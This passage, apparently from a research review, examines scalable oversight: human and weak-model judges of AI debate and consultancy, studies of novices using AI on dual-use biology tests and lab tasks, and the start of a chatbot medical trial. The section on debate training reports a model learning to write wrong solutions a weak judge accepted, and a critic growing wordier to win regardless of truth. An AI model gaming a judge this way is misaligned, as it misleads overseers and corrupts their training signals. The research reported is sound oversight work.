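Anyone who has heard of Concorde knows which debater is lying, but the debate contains no proof that the aircraft existed. In a debate about a QuALITY story, a debater could have quoted a sentence from the story about the disputed fact. Without a text to quote, one side can deny a fact, and the judge has to rely on memory and on which account sounds more plausible.

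Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Among the 80 in the consultancy condition, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. The debates did move people toward the truth. After them, 19 people changed from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 did the reverse. If the changes had been unrelated to the truth, the split would have been about 13 or 14 to 9 or 10, because more people had started out wrong than right.

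The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate, however. The debate group began 10 points below the consultancy group and 9 below chance, which left it more room to improve. In two of the study's other experiments, another 232 people read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. With them included, accuracy across 324 people rose 10 points, from 48.5% to 58.6%. The improvement is still real, but on questions with two options, someone who knew only about one answer in six and guessed the rest would be expected to score about 58.6%.

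Most of the improvement in the main condition came from people who began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Debate raised their accuracy on the specific statements from 20% to 44%, so they still got most of them wrong. People who began with the correct general belief improved from 62% to 70%.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading one debate helped people answer another question on the same topic. Of the 89 participants, 58.4% answered correctly. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but with so few participants, the result is compatible with guessing.

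Combining judgments improved accuracy more. The researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% beforehand and 62.2% afterward, but their confidence continued to rise.

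Style can also sway a verdict. In October 2026, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues published *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, in which 369 people judged AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, the researchers made one side wordier or had it use more jargon, rely more on fallacies or insist more on its first point. This moved verdicts 8.6 points toward that side, whether or not it was right. People were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed for each of the four stories, so some of that gap may be because two of the mysteries were easier.

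### AI judges of the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges. Without further instructions, these models could already answer most of the questions correctly. In a second test, the researchers told each model to assume either the true or the false general belief about the topic, so that it would start out wrong about as often as people did.

| Judge | No assigned belief, before and after debate | Assigned belief, before and after debate |
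|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 52% → 53% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 54% → 61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60% |

The study's title compares how much people and these models improve, not how accurately they judge. All five models scored at least 79% after a debate when they had no assigned belief, while people scored about 59%. A model that starts at 93% can improve by at most 7 percentage points.

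The assigned-belief results are closer to a fair comparison, and they are mixed. GPT-4o improved by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10, both statistically significant, and Gemini's gain is as large as the human gain in the pooled data. The other three models hardly changed. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have been confusing, because they told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to abandon it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may only have been following the first instruction.

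Three much smaller models did worse, with no significant improvement in any version of the test. Without an assigned belief, Google's Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but still able to evaluate their arguments. People fit that description only loosely, since they differ from small models in many ways besides ability.

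### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Debate beat consultancy in every human study described here except the one with GPT-4 as a weak debater. But an ordinary consultant is wrong half the time by design. Someone who always believes the consultant will score 50%, so the advice helps only people who can tell when to reject it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the usual case as a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Unlike the consultant's, that answer is right far more than half the time on many questions.

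Open consultancy is closer to this situation, because the adviser argues for the answer it thinks is correct. Results from ordinary consultancy give a rough idea of how accurate people would be with it. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges chose the right answer in 84% of sessions where the consultant defended it and in 37% of sessions where the consultant defended a wrong one. If people responded the same way to a consultant that was right 70% of the time, they would score 0.7 × 84 + 0.3 × 37, or about 70%, the same as with debate. With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, they would score 79%.

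Michael and colleagues' human consultants would have to be right more often, 86% of the time, for judges to match the 84% accuracy they reached with debate. This is because judges were right about 88% of the time with honest consultants and 60% with dishonest ones. An honest expert who had read the story would easily be right that often. These calculations probably underestimate judges' accuracy with open consultancy, since people would trust an adviser more if they knew it was usually right.

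People could also copy the model's answer, so the table compares, where the studies allow, the accuracy of human judges with that of a model answering alone.

| Study | Unaided, or before help (U) | Ordinary consultancy (A) | Debate (A) | Model alone (M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | about 50% | 74% | 84% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% | 92.5%, with the story |
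| Rahman and colleagues | 61–63% | 60% | 70% | – |
| Carro and colleagues, main debate condition | 41–51% | 49% | 58% | 85–93%, five models |

In Khan and colleagues' study, GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% on a similar set of questions when it could read the story, so judges who copied its answers would probably have done slightly better than those who followed a debate. Carro and colleagues' participants would have done far better by asking any of the five models in the study's main comparison for the answer than by reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The study did not measure how often Opus was right, but all five models scored about 85% or more, and the researchers had chosen them to be weaker than Opus.

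There is still a good case for ordinary consultancy, which Michael and colleagues designed to show what could go wrong if training rewarded a model for convincing people instead of for being right. An honest model's accuracy doesn't protect people from a model that has learned to deceive. If an adviser in open consultancy chose to defend a wrong answer, the judge would be in the same position as when ordinary consultancy assigns the adviser a wrong answer. Rahman and colleagues' judges were right 37% of the time in those cases. In a debate between two answers, one of them correct, one debater always argues for the correct answer.

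Using a consultant that is wrong half the time also reduces the number of judgments an experiment needs. Recchia and colleagues note that it lets researchers study right and wrong advice with equal precision. When a model is right nine times in ten, only a tenth of the sessions contain an error to catch. To reliably detect an improvement in accuracy from 90% to 93%, an experiment would need about 1,350 independent judgments in each group, three times as many as Rahman and colleagues collected.

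But Recchia and colleagues point out that people who expect an adviser to be wrong half the time have little reason to trust it too much. Ordinary consultancy therefore can't show whether a method keeps people from relying too much on a model they know is usually right.

Even when debate beats ordinary consultancy, the debaters' replies to each other may contribute little. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) also tested a format in which two consultants each argued for a different answer without responding to each other. The judge was another model. On easier questions, debate beat ordinary consultancy by 9 points but the two-consultant format by only 0.3. On harder questions, it beat ordinary consultancy by 9 points and the two-consultant format by 3.7. Most of the benefit apparently came from the judge seeing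 a case for both answers.

Recchia and colleagues report that open consultancy is "difficult to beat reliably", even when the adviser has not been trained to be persuasive. As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to show human judges of a debate doing better than people who were given a current model's preferred answer and its reasons. The nearest test is probably Recchia and colleagues' conversation experiment, where even the people who first read arguments for both answers did not score higher than the model alone.

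## Weaker AI models as substitutes for non-expert judges

Comparing debate properly with a current model's preferred answer would take thousands of human judgments. The comparison is far cheaper if a second, weaker AI model judges in place of a layperson. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model that cost 15 cents per million tokens (words or pieces of words). At that price, reading a 2,000-token debate costs about three hundredths of a cent, whereas the freelancers who researched legal and medical questions earned $17.50 per question.

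In these simulations, a strong model gives advice, or two strong models argue, and a weak model reads the transcript and decides. Researchers then compare the weak model's accuracy with and without this help. Its unaided score represents a non-expert's accuracy without help. Researchers can also choose how much the strong and weak models differ in ability, and test different judges on the same transcripts.

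### With and without a hidden text

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports a large early study of this kind at Google DeepMind. The researchers took 128 questions from each of nine tests and cut the answers to two per question. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the advice and debated. The judges were three weaker models and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

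In three of the tests, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. One was a version of GPQA in which the debaters had an expert's explanation of the correct answer. Five other tests, including ordinary GPQA and MMLU, were closed-book. Everyone saw only the question and its two answers, so the debaters' only advantage over the judge was greater ability. The table shows how judges did after a debate compared with answering alone.

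| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | Closed-book questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = .037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = .1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Debate helped little or not at all on closed-book questions, which are closer to the situation of a layperson facing an expert question. Kenton and colleagues consider the two mid-strength judges the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to use the arguments and no debater was stronger than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debate beat ordinary consultancy on both kinds of question, as it usually does with human judges.

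The researchers also read 12 logic-puzzle debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, even though the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. The researchers suspect that models learn in training to answer questions directly and get little practice at judging arguments. A follow-up, *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, supports this explanation. It found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini did benefit from debates between copies of GPT-4o after extra training as judges, on questions of suitable difficulty.

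Kenton's team also tested open consultancy, in which an adviser argues for the answer it prefers. On closed-book questions, that answer was right 84% of the time, and judges tended to accept it whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, judges rejected more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones. Overall, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with or without the opponent, and the weaker judges were less accurate with one. No one seems to have run this comparison of consultancy and debate with people.

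### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports better results from a different kind of debate. One copy of a strong model writes an answer and defends it. A second copy, the critic, decides whether it agrees and explains why. Neither copy has to defend something it considers false. The judge then labels the answer correct or incorrect. The paper compares this debate with open consultancy, which uses the same answer and defense but has no critic.

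The questions were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of colored grids. Neither set requires specialist knowledge, and a judge can check an answer to either by working through an example.

Elasky and colleagues measured the judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy, because a judge that approves every answer has high accuracy whenever most answers are correct. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, "correct" and "incorrect". Each F1 score is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the judge's uses of that label that were right, and R is the share of answers truly in that category that the judge labeled correctly. If 74% of answers are correct, a judge that approves every answer has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only 43%, because its F1 score for the "incorrect" label is zero.

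| Debater and judge | Questions | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Macro-F1 gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
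| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The gap in solving ability doesn't predict which pairs benefit, since it is about 9 points in both the first pair and the gpt-oss pair, but debate helped only the first. Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic writes. In the three pairs that benefited, judges nearly always did their own checking. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67–82% of the reviewed cases without a critic but in only 16–31% with one, because it tended to summarize what the critic wrote instead of testing it.

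The researchers gave the first pair's transcripts to the larger Qwen model to see how the gain depends on the judge. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Scores after debate hardly changed, while scores after consultancy rose from 69% to 81%, because the stronger judge could spot more of the errors by itself.

These two conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from five pairs of models, and in each pair either both held or neither did. The first pair's gain also depended on the prompt. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the answer's defender and devise its own check, which led it to reject some correct answers when it was given only one side's argument. With simpler instructions, the gain was 7.3 points.

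If the second condition applies to people too, a critic will probably be less help to non-experts on expert-level questions. The critic may know far more chemistry than a layperson, but the layperson can't test a claim about a reaction the way a judge can trace through a few lines of code.

### When the advisers disagree

Jiang and colleagues used questions much closer to expert level, drawn from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate subjects. They gave the questions to two pairs of strong models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and the open models GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. They kept the 620 cases in which the two models in a pair disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and the small Gemma-3-4B.

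In the debate condition, each adviser had to defend its first answer for five rounds. Jiang and colleagues propose an alternative, disagreement resolution, in which the advisers look for the exact point on which they differ and may adopt each other's answer. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and the judge then decides. In a third condition, the judge read independent arguments from both advisers. The table gives simple averages across the pairs and judges.

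| | GPQA | SuperGPQA | Humanity's Last Exam | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 24% | 17% | 17% | 19.6% |
| Two independent arguments | 56% | 59% | 55% | 57.0% |
| Debate | 57% | 52% | 38% | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 71% | 66% | 49% | 62.1% |
| Always copying the stronger adviser | 63% | 69% | 62% | 64.6% |

With debate, the judge was no more accurate overall than if it had picked at random between the two advisers' answers, and it was less accurate on Humanity's Last Exam. Picking at random would score 50%, because one adviser was always right. Without advisers, the judge had to choose among all the options, so the fact that it scored 30 points higher with debate doesn't mean the arguments helped.

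Testing only on questions where the advisers disagree also magnifies the differences between methods. Suppose that two advisers answer 1,000 questions. Both are right on 600, both are wrong on 150, and only one is right on the other 250. A judge who accepts every shared answer scores 75.5% overall with a method that gets 62.1% of the disputed questions right, and 72.3% with one that gets 49.2% right. A lead of 13 points on the disputed questions becomes a lead of about 3 on the full set. Neither method corrects the 150 shared mistakes, which a layperson would find hardest to notice.

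The judge contributed almost nothing to the success of disagreement resolution. The advisers reached agreement in about 98% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 of them, even though more than a third of the agreed answers were wrong. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how well two strong models settle a dispute. This also explains why, in a further test with GPT-4 as a stronger judge, resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lost by about 3 for the others. Jiang and colleagues think weak judges find an agreed answer easier to verify, but GPT-4o-mini accepted nearly all of them, so it wasn't verifying much.

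The advisers' discussion itself improved accuracy under resolution, but not under debate. Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on a balanced selection of questions, where each adviser was right about half the time and copying either would score about 50%. Resolution averaged 59% and debate 42%. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam with GPT-4o and Claude, where resolution scored about 35%, so the discussion usually ended in the wrong answer.

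### Training on a weak judge's verdicts

Because model judgments cost little, researchers can also study the effects of training an adviser on them for a long time. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. They used RLAIF, which rewards a model according to an AI judge's verdicts. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves about 67% of such problems.

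Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its rewards kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

The researchers held the critic to a limit of up to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every dispute, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favored long texts. Wordiness and other tricks of style also swayed the human judges of the detective-story debates. But nobody has trained debaters against people for this long, so researchers don't know whether people would be as easy to exploit or would start to ignore the critic.

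### How far a model resembles a layperson

Simulations are best for showing how a result changes with the difference in ability, because researchers can swap in a stronger judge, as Elasky and colleagues did, but cannot adjust a person's ability in that way.

Laypeople and small models differ from strong models in different ways. A small model has been trained on some chemistry and law, so it may have the terms without reasoning well about them, while a layperson may reason well without knowing the terms. This may be why reading a closed-book debate made Carro and colleagues' human participants more accurate, while weak model judges have mostly gained little. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and their model judges probably had most of the facts already.

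GPT-4o-mini also accepted suggestions more readily than people did. It accepted practically every agreed answer, whereas people who saw GPT-5-mini's two suggestions often rejected both. Models also differ from one another. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged better when a stronger model advised it, while the small Qwen-2.5-7B was swayed as much by a weak adviser as by a strong one. A model processes the whole transcript, whereas people can skip parts, get tired or lose interest in the fee. Many of the freelancers also searched the web and took a lack of contradictions as proof, which a model judge doesn't do. The GPT-4o "user" in the ChatBench study was too accurate to stand in for real users.

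Weak and strong models may also make the same mistakes, since they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how one model grades others. The grader overrated weaker models because it passed wrong answers that matched its own, and it underrated stronger models because it marked some of their correct answers wrong. In a simulated consultancy, these errors would make the judge accept bad advice that a person with different misconceptions might question, and reject good advice. A simulation can therefore underestimate how well people would do, or overestimate it if the small model's background knowledge lets it catch errors that a layperson would miss.

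Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three leading models from different companies, each 91–93% accurate at judging which of two answers is better. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, if two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, the second is wrong in about 60% of the cases where the first is wrong, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company.

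Majority votes show a similar contrast between people and models. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate clearly improved the votes of groups of three people, but groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 improved only from 50.5% to 53.8%, which could be chance. The researchers had told two copies in each group to start from one belief and the third from the opposite belief, so the vote mostly reproduced the majority's starting belief.

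## Novices with AI models on expert biology questions

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested how many more expert questions people with little or no laboratory experience could answer with leading AI models than with web search alone. ("In silico" means done on a computer.) Participants with the models could spend an hour or more on a question, look things up, and compare several models' answers, whereas a small model that stands in for a layperson reads a transcript and decides within seconds.

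### Two groups of novices

Ten people answered the written questions over two months. Most had studied subjects such as English, film, psychology or sociology. They earned $28 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. They alternated between questions where they could use AI models and questions where they could only search the web. Because the same ten people produced both sets of scores, a difference in ability between two groups can't explain the results.

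With AI, novices could use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models. Once an hour, they could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but few people used it. Without AI, they used ordinary web search with the AI summaries turned off, so unaided accuracy here means accuracy with web search.

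For most of the written questions, participants had up to 90 minutes per question. They recorded their best guess and confidence every half hour, and could stop once they had made no progress since the last entry.

Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python, attempted longer tasks of up to 13 hours. Each person usually did one task, either with or without AI, so only about 15 people attempted any given task. On one programming task, the average score was 77.8% with AI and 16.7% without, which would be consistent with seven of nine people succeeding with AI and one of six without it.

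On the longest task, people with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the most important research paper on the subject, and they suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage because nobody had to find the paper. If they are right, part of AI's benefit on the other tasks comes from finding the right source quickly.

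### Scores on the written questions

In three of the tests, each question comes with four to ten statements, and the person must pick out all the true ones. The Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting experiments with viruses, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work with microbes that infect people. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers techniques that a panel of experts considered essential in any molecular biology laboratory, according to its developer, the biosecurity organization SecureBio. LAB-Bench tests skills such as reading figures and searching the literature, and each of its questions has one right option.

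| Question set | Questions used | Novices with web search (U) | Novices with AI (A) | Experts without AI (E) | Best model alone (M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | – |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 28 | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
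| Humanity's Last Exam | 18 | – | 27.8% | – | 21.1% |

The uplift was 22.6 percentage points on the virology test and 30.9 on the pathogen test. Novices with AI outscored the experts on both, so they closed more than the full gap between unassisted novices and experts. The share closed was (27.7 − 5.1) / (22.2 − 5.1), or about 132%, on the virology test and (41.3 − 10.4) / (31.0 − 10.4), or 150%, on the pathogen test. Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of their tests. Assisted novices beat the experts on three and scored 7 points lower than them on the molecular biology test.

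These shares look less impressive beside the models' own scores. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 alone scored 43.8% on the virology test. A novice who copied answers of that quality would have closed about 226% of the gap. Assisted novices scored 24 points below the best model on the molecular biology test and 18 points below it on LAB-Bench.

The best model is a demanding comparison, because Zhang and colleagues could identify it only after marking the answers, and a novice choosing among several chatbots doesn't know which is strongest in molecular biology. The average model is arguably a fairer comparison, and it scored 41.1% on the pathogen test, almost exactly the same as the novices. So on that test, ten people with up to an hour and a half per question did about as well as someone who picked a model at random and accepted its answers.

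Humanity's Last Exam is the only written set in the table on which novices beat the best model. One participant answered each of the 18 questions, and five answers were right (27.8%). The best model averaged 3.8 right answers (21.1%), so the novices led by about one question. Some participants found questions from this exam posted online in full, so Zhang and colleagues stopped using it early, which helps explain why there are so few questions. They take the result to suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on more open-ended questions, but a lead of about one question, on a test some of whose questions were online, is very weak evidence for that.

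### An odds ratio

The study's headline result is that novices with AI were "4.16 times more accurate". This figure is an odds ratio, which compares right answers per wrong answer. At 5% accuracy, a person gets one right for every 19 wrong, and at 17%, one right for every 4.9 wrong. Dividing 19 by 4.9 gives about 3.9, and the difference from 4.16 comes from rounding in the two percentages.

Zhang and colleagues also report that, after adjusting for variability in the data, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with AI, making them roughly 3.4 times as accurate. The higher the starting accuracy, the more the odds ratio exceeds this ratio of accuracies. For people who already get half the questions right, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean a rise to 81%, only 1.6 times as many correct answers.

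The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds to an assisted accuracy of 12% to 27%, given an unassisted accuracy of 5%. Accuracy more than doubles even at the low end, so there is little doubt that assistance improved it. The adjusted 17% is lower than every assisted score in the table, probably because the statistical model accounts for differences between people and between questions, which produces lower figures than a simple average when most answers are wrong.

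### Experts with half an hour

Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. Novices had up to 90 minutes. With more time, the experts might well have caught up, since they trailed by only 5.5 points on the virology test.

Time alone does not explain the uplift. Novices with web search had the same 90 minutes but scored 5.1% on the virology test, and their scores hardly improved as they spent more time. One wrote that the sources they found were "far too complex for me to understand". An expert can read those sources, so an extra hour probably helps an expert much more than it helps a novice without AI.

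Zhang and colleagues could have used their own data to make a fairer comparison, between the novices' best guesses after 30 minutes and the experts' answers. On the pathogen test, novices with AI scored higher as the session went on, so they may have gained some of their 10-point lead after the experts would have run out of time.

The scores also depend on all-or-nothing marking, which gives a person who gets five of six statements right the same zero as a person who gets none right. If every question had six statements and people judged each one independently, the virology scores would correspond to the following accuracy on single statements.

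| | Whole question right | Single statement right |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with web search | 5.1% | 61% |
| Experts | 22.2% | 78% |
| Novices with AI | 27.7% | 81% |
| o3 alone | 43.8% | 87% |

The right-hand column gives the sixth root of each score. The fivefold difference between novices with and without AI becomes 81% versus 61%, and the novices' lead over the experts shrinks to 3 percentage points. These figures are rough, because real questions vary in length and mistakes within a question tend to occur together. But they show how all-or-nothing scoring can turn modest differences in knowledge into large ratios.

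The scoring also has the advantage that guessing rarely works. Someone who picks statements at random answers a four-statement question correctly one time in 16 and a ten-statement question about one time in 1,000. Novices' 5.1% score with web search may therefore be close to chance on the shorter questions. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many statements a person would have had to add or remove to be correct, which gives credit for nearly correct answers. Novices with AI did better on that measure too, on all three tests and at every half-hour check.

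The novices' lead over the experts on the virology test could be due to chance because the samples are small. The paper lists two participants per question, so novices gave at most 120 answers with AI, and their score of 27.7% has a margin of error of at least 8 percentage points. On the pathogen test, the margin of error is about 11 points, slightly more than the novices' 10-point lead over the experts.

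The expert score may not cover the same questions that the novices answered. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* gives the experts' average on the virology test as 22.1%, almost identical to the 22.2% in Zhang and colleagues' study. That suggests the 22.2% comes from the whole test, of which novices answered only 60 questions. If those 60 were easier than average, the comparison overstates how well the novices did relative to the experts. However, the experts in that earlier work had the advantage of answering only questions from their own specialties.

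These problems weaken the claim that novices with AI outperform experts. Still, with AI, novices who could answer almost none of the virology questions reached roughly the level that specialists reach in half an hour without it, a remarkable change for people with degrees in English and film. But many specialists now have AI models too, and the study didn't give its experts the same help, as Cotra had suggested doing when models surpass people. Models have also improved since then, and an unreleased one that SecureBio tested did better than every expert on the virology test.

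### Certainty and deference

When novices said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without it. AI therefore improved calibration somewhat, but novices with AI also said they were nearly certain far more often. If they claimed complete certainty at least a fifth more often than novices without AI, they would have given more wrong answers with complete certainty.

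Part of the overconfidence may come from the question format. Someone who is 95% sure about each of six statements should be only about 74% sure of having all six right, but people tend not to multiply the probabilities. This can't be the whole explanation, because 45% accuracy is still far below 74%.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices who deferred more to the models scored better, but don't say by how much. However, according to an analysis of the novices' notes, 83% checked some of the models' claims, and about half were unsure which model to believe. One participant working on a virology question noticed that Claude's answer accepted the use of water in a procedure, while Gemini's explained why water could make the cells come loose. The participant then researched the point elsewhere.

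All-or-nothing scoring makes it risky to change a model's answers. If the model has judged all six statements correctly, a person who changes any of its answers loses the whole mark. If it has made one mistake, the person gains the mark only by correcting that answer and leaving the other five alone. Someone who is less accurate than the model and changes some of its answers will usually lose more marks than they gain.

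The link between deference and accuracy may also reflect how hard the questions were, like the link between long conversations and wrong answers in the 2022 transcripts. The models probably disagree more often on hard questions, which gives people more reason to check. Also, an AI model classified the participants' behavior from their written notes, so someone who checked an answer without mentioning it would count as not having checked.

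### From answers to laboratory work

A person who can pick the right statements about an experiment may still be unable to carry one out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory with harmless materials. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, about half of them in biology-related fields, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the web and 76 to use the web alone. The models came from the same three companies and the same period as those in the question study.

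Participants came in for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use AI models. The researchers then gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, so participants had to work out which methods, materials and equipment to use. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

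The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The table also includes rates for individual tasks from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

| Task | Web only | Web and AI |
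|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes with a pipette | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

AI made no significant difference to the main result or to any single task. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks and got further through most of the steps within them. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

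The trial can rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The tasks turned out to be much harder, with only nine successes across both groups. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI.

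The ratio of 1.4 here is not directly comparable to the 3.4 from the question study, because the people in the trial knew more science and because ratios are larger when the unaided score is close to zero, as it was on the virology questions. Even so, the models that helped novices match experts on written questions gave them at most modest help with laboratory work.

One reason is that an expert has already described the experiment in the exam question, using the right terms and leaving out whatever doesn't matter. In the laboratory, a novice has to notice that something is wrong and describe it well enough for a model to help. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* similarly notes that tests built from published figures may miss the failed experiments and unclear images of ordinary work. Photographs could have reduced how much novices had to describe, but 40%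 of the participants with AI never uploaded one. Participants who used the models more were also no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote for the evaluation organization METR (2026) that a trial like this measures the combined effect of what a model can do and how well people can use it. Many participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well, in which case people with more practice would have gained more.

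Another possible reason is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as keeping samples free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows the movements. But the results only partly fit this explanation. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the people without AI managed it. AI seemed to help most with cell culture, and it did not help people complete the DNA task, even though much of the planning for that task can be done on a computer.

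This is partly because the models often gave incorrect advice, which novices were poorly placed to recognize. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis had counted 56 participants with AI as choosing the right materials for the DNA task, but the notebooks showed that many of them had also ordered wrong materials and then used those. In their last attempt, only 29 of the 77 used materials and a method that could have worked.

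Of those 29 people, 12 (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial could show a larger uplift, because they found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded requests better. Better advice on materials and methods would give more people a workable plan, but it would not by itself have helped the 17 who already had one and failed.

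## Members of the public using chatbots for medical questions

Like the novices in the laboratory, people who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms have to describe the problem themselves. They must decide what to mention without knowing which details matter, and then interpret the reply.

### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people use chatbots for medical questions. They recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific and asked each to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten written scenarios. Three doctors wrote the scenarios, all about fairly common conditions. In one, a student gets a sudden, severe headache during an evening at the cinema. The scenarios also described the patient's lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out which details were relevant.

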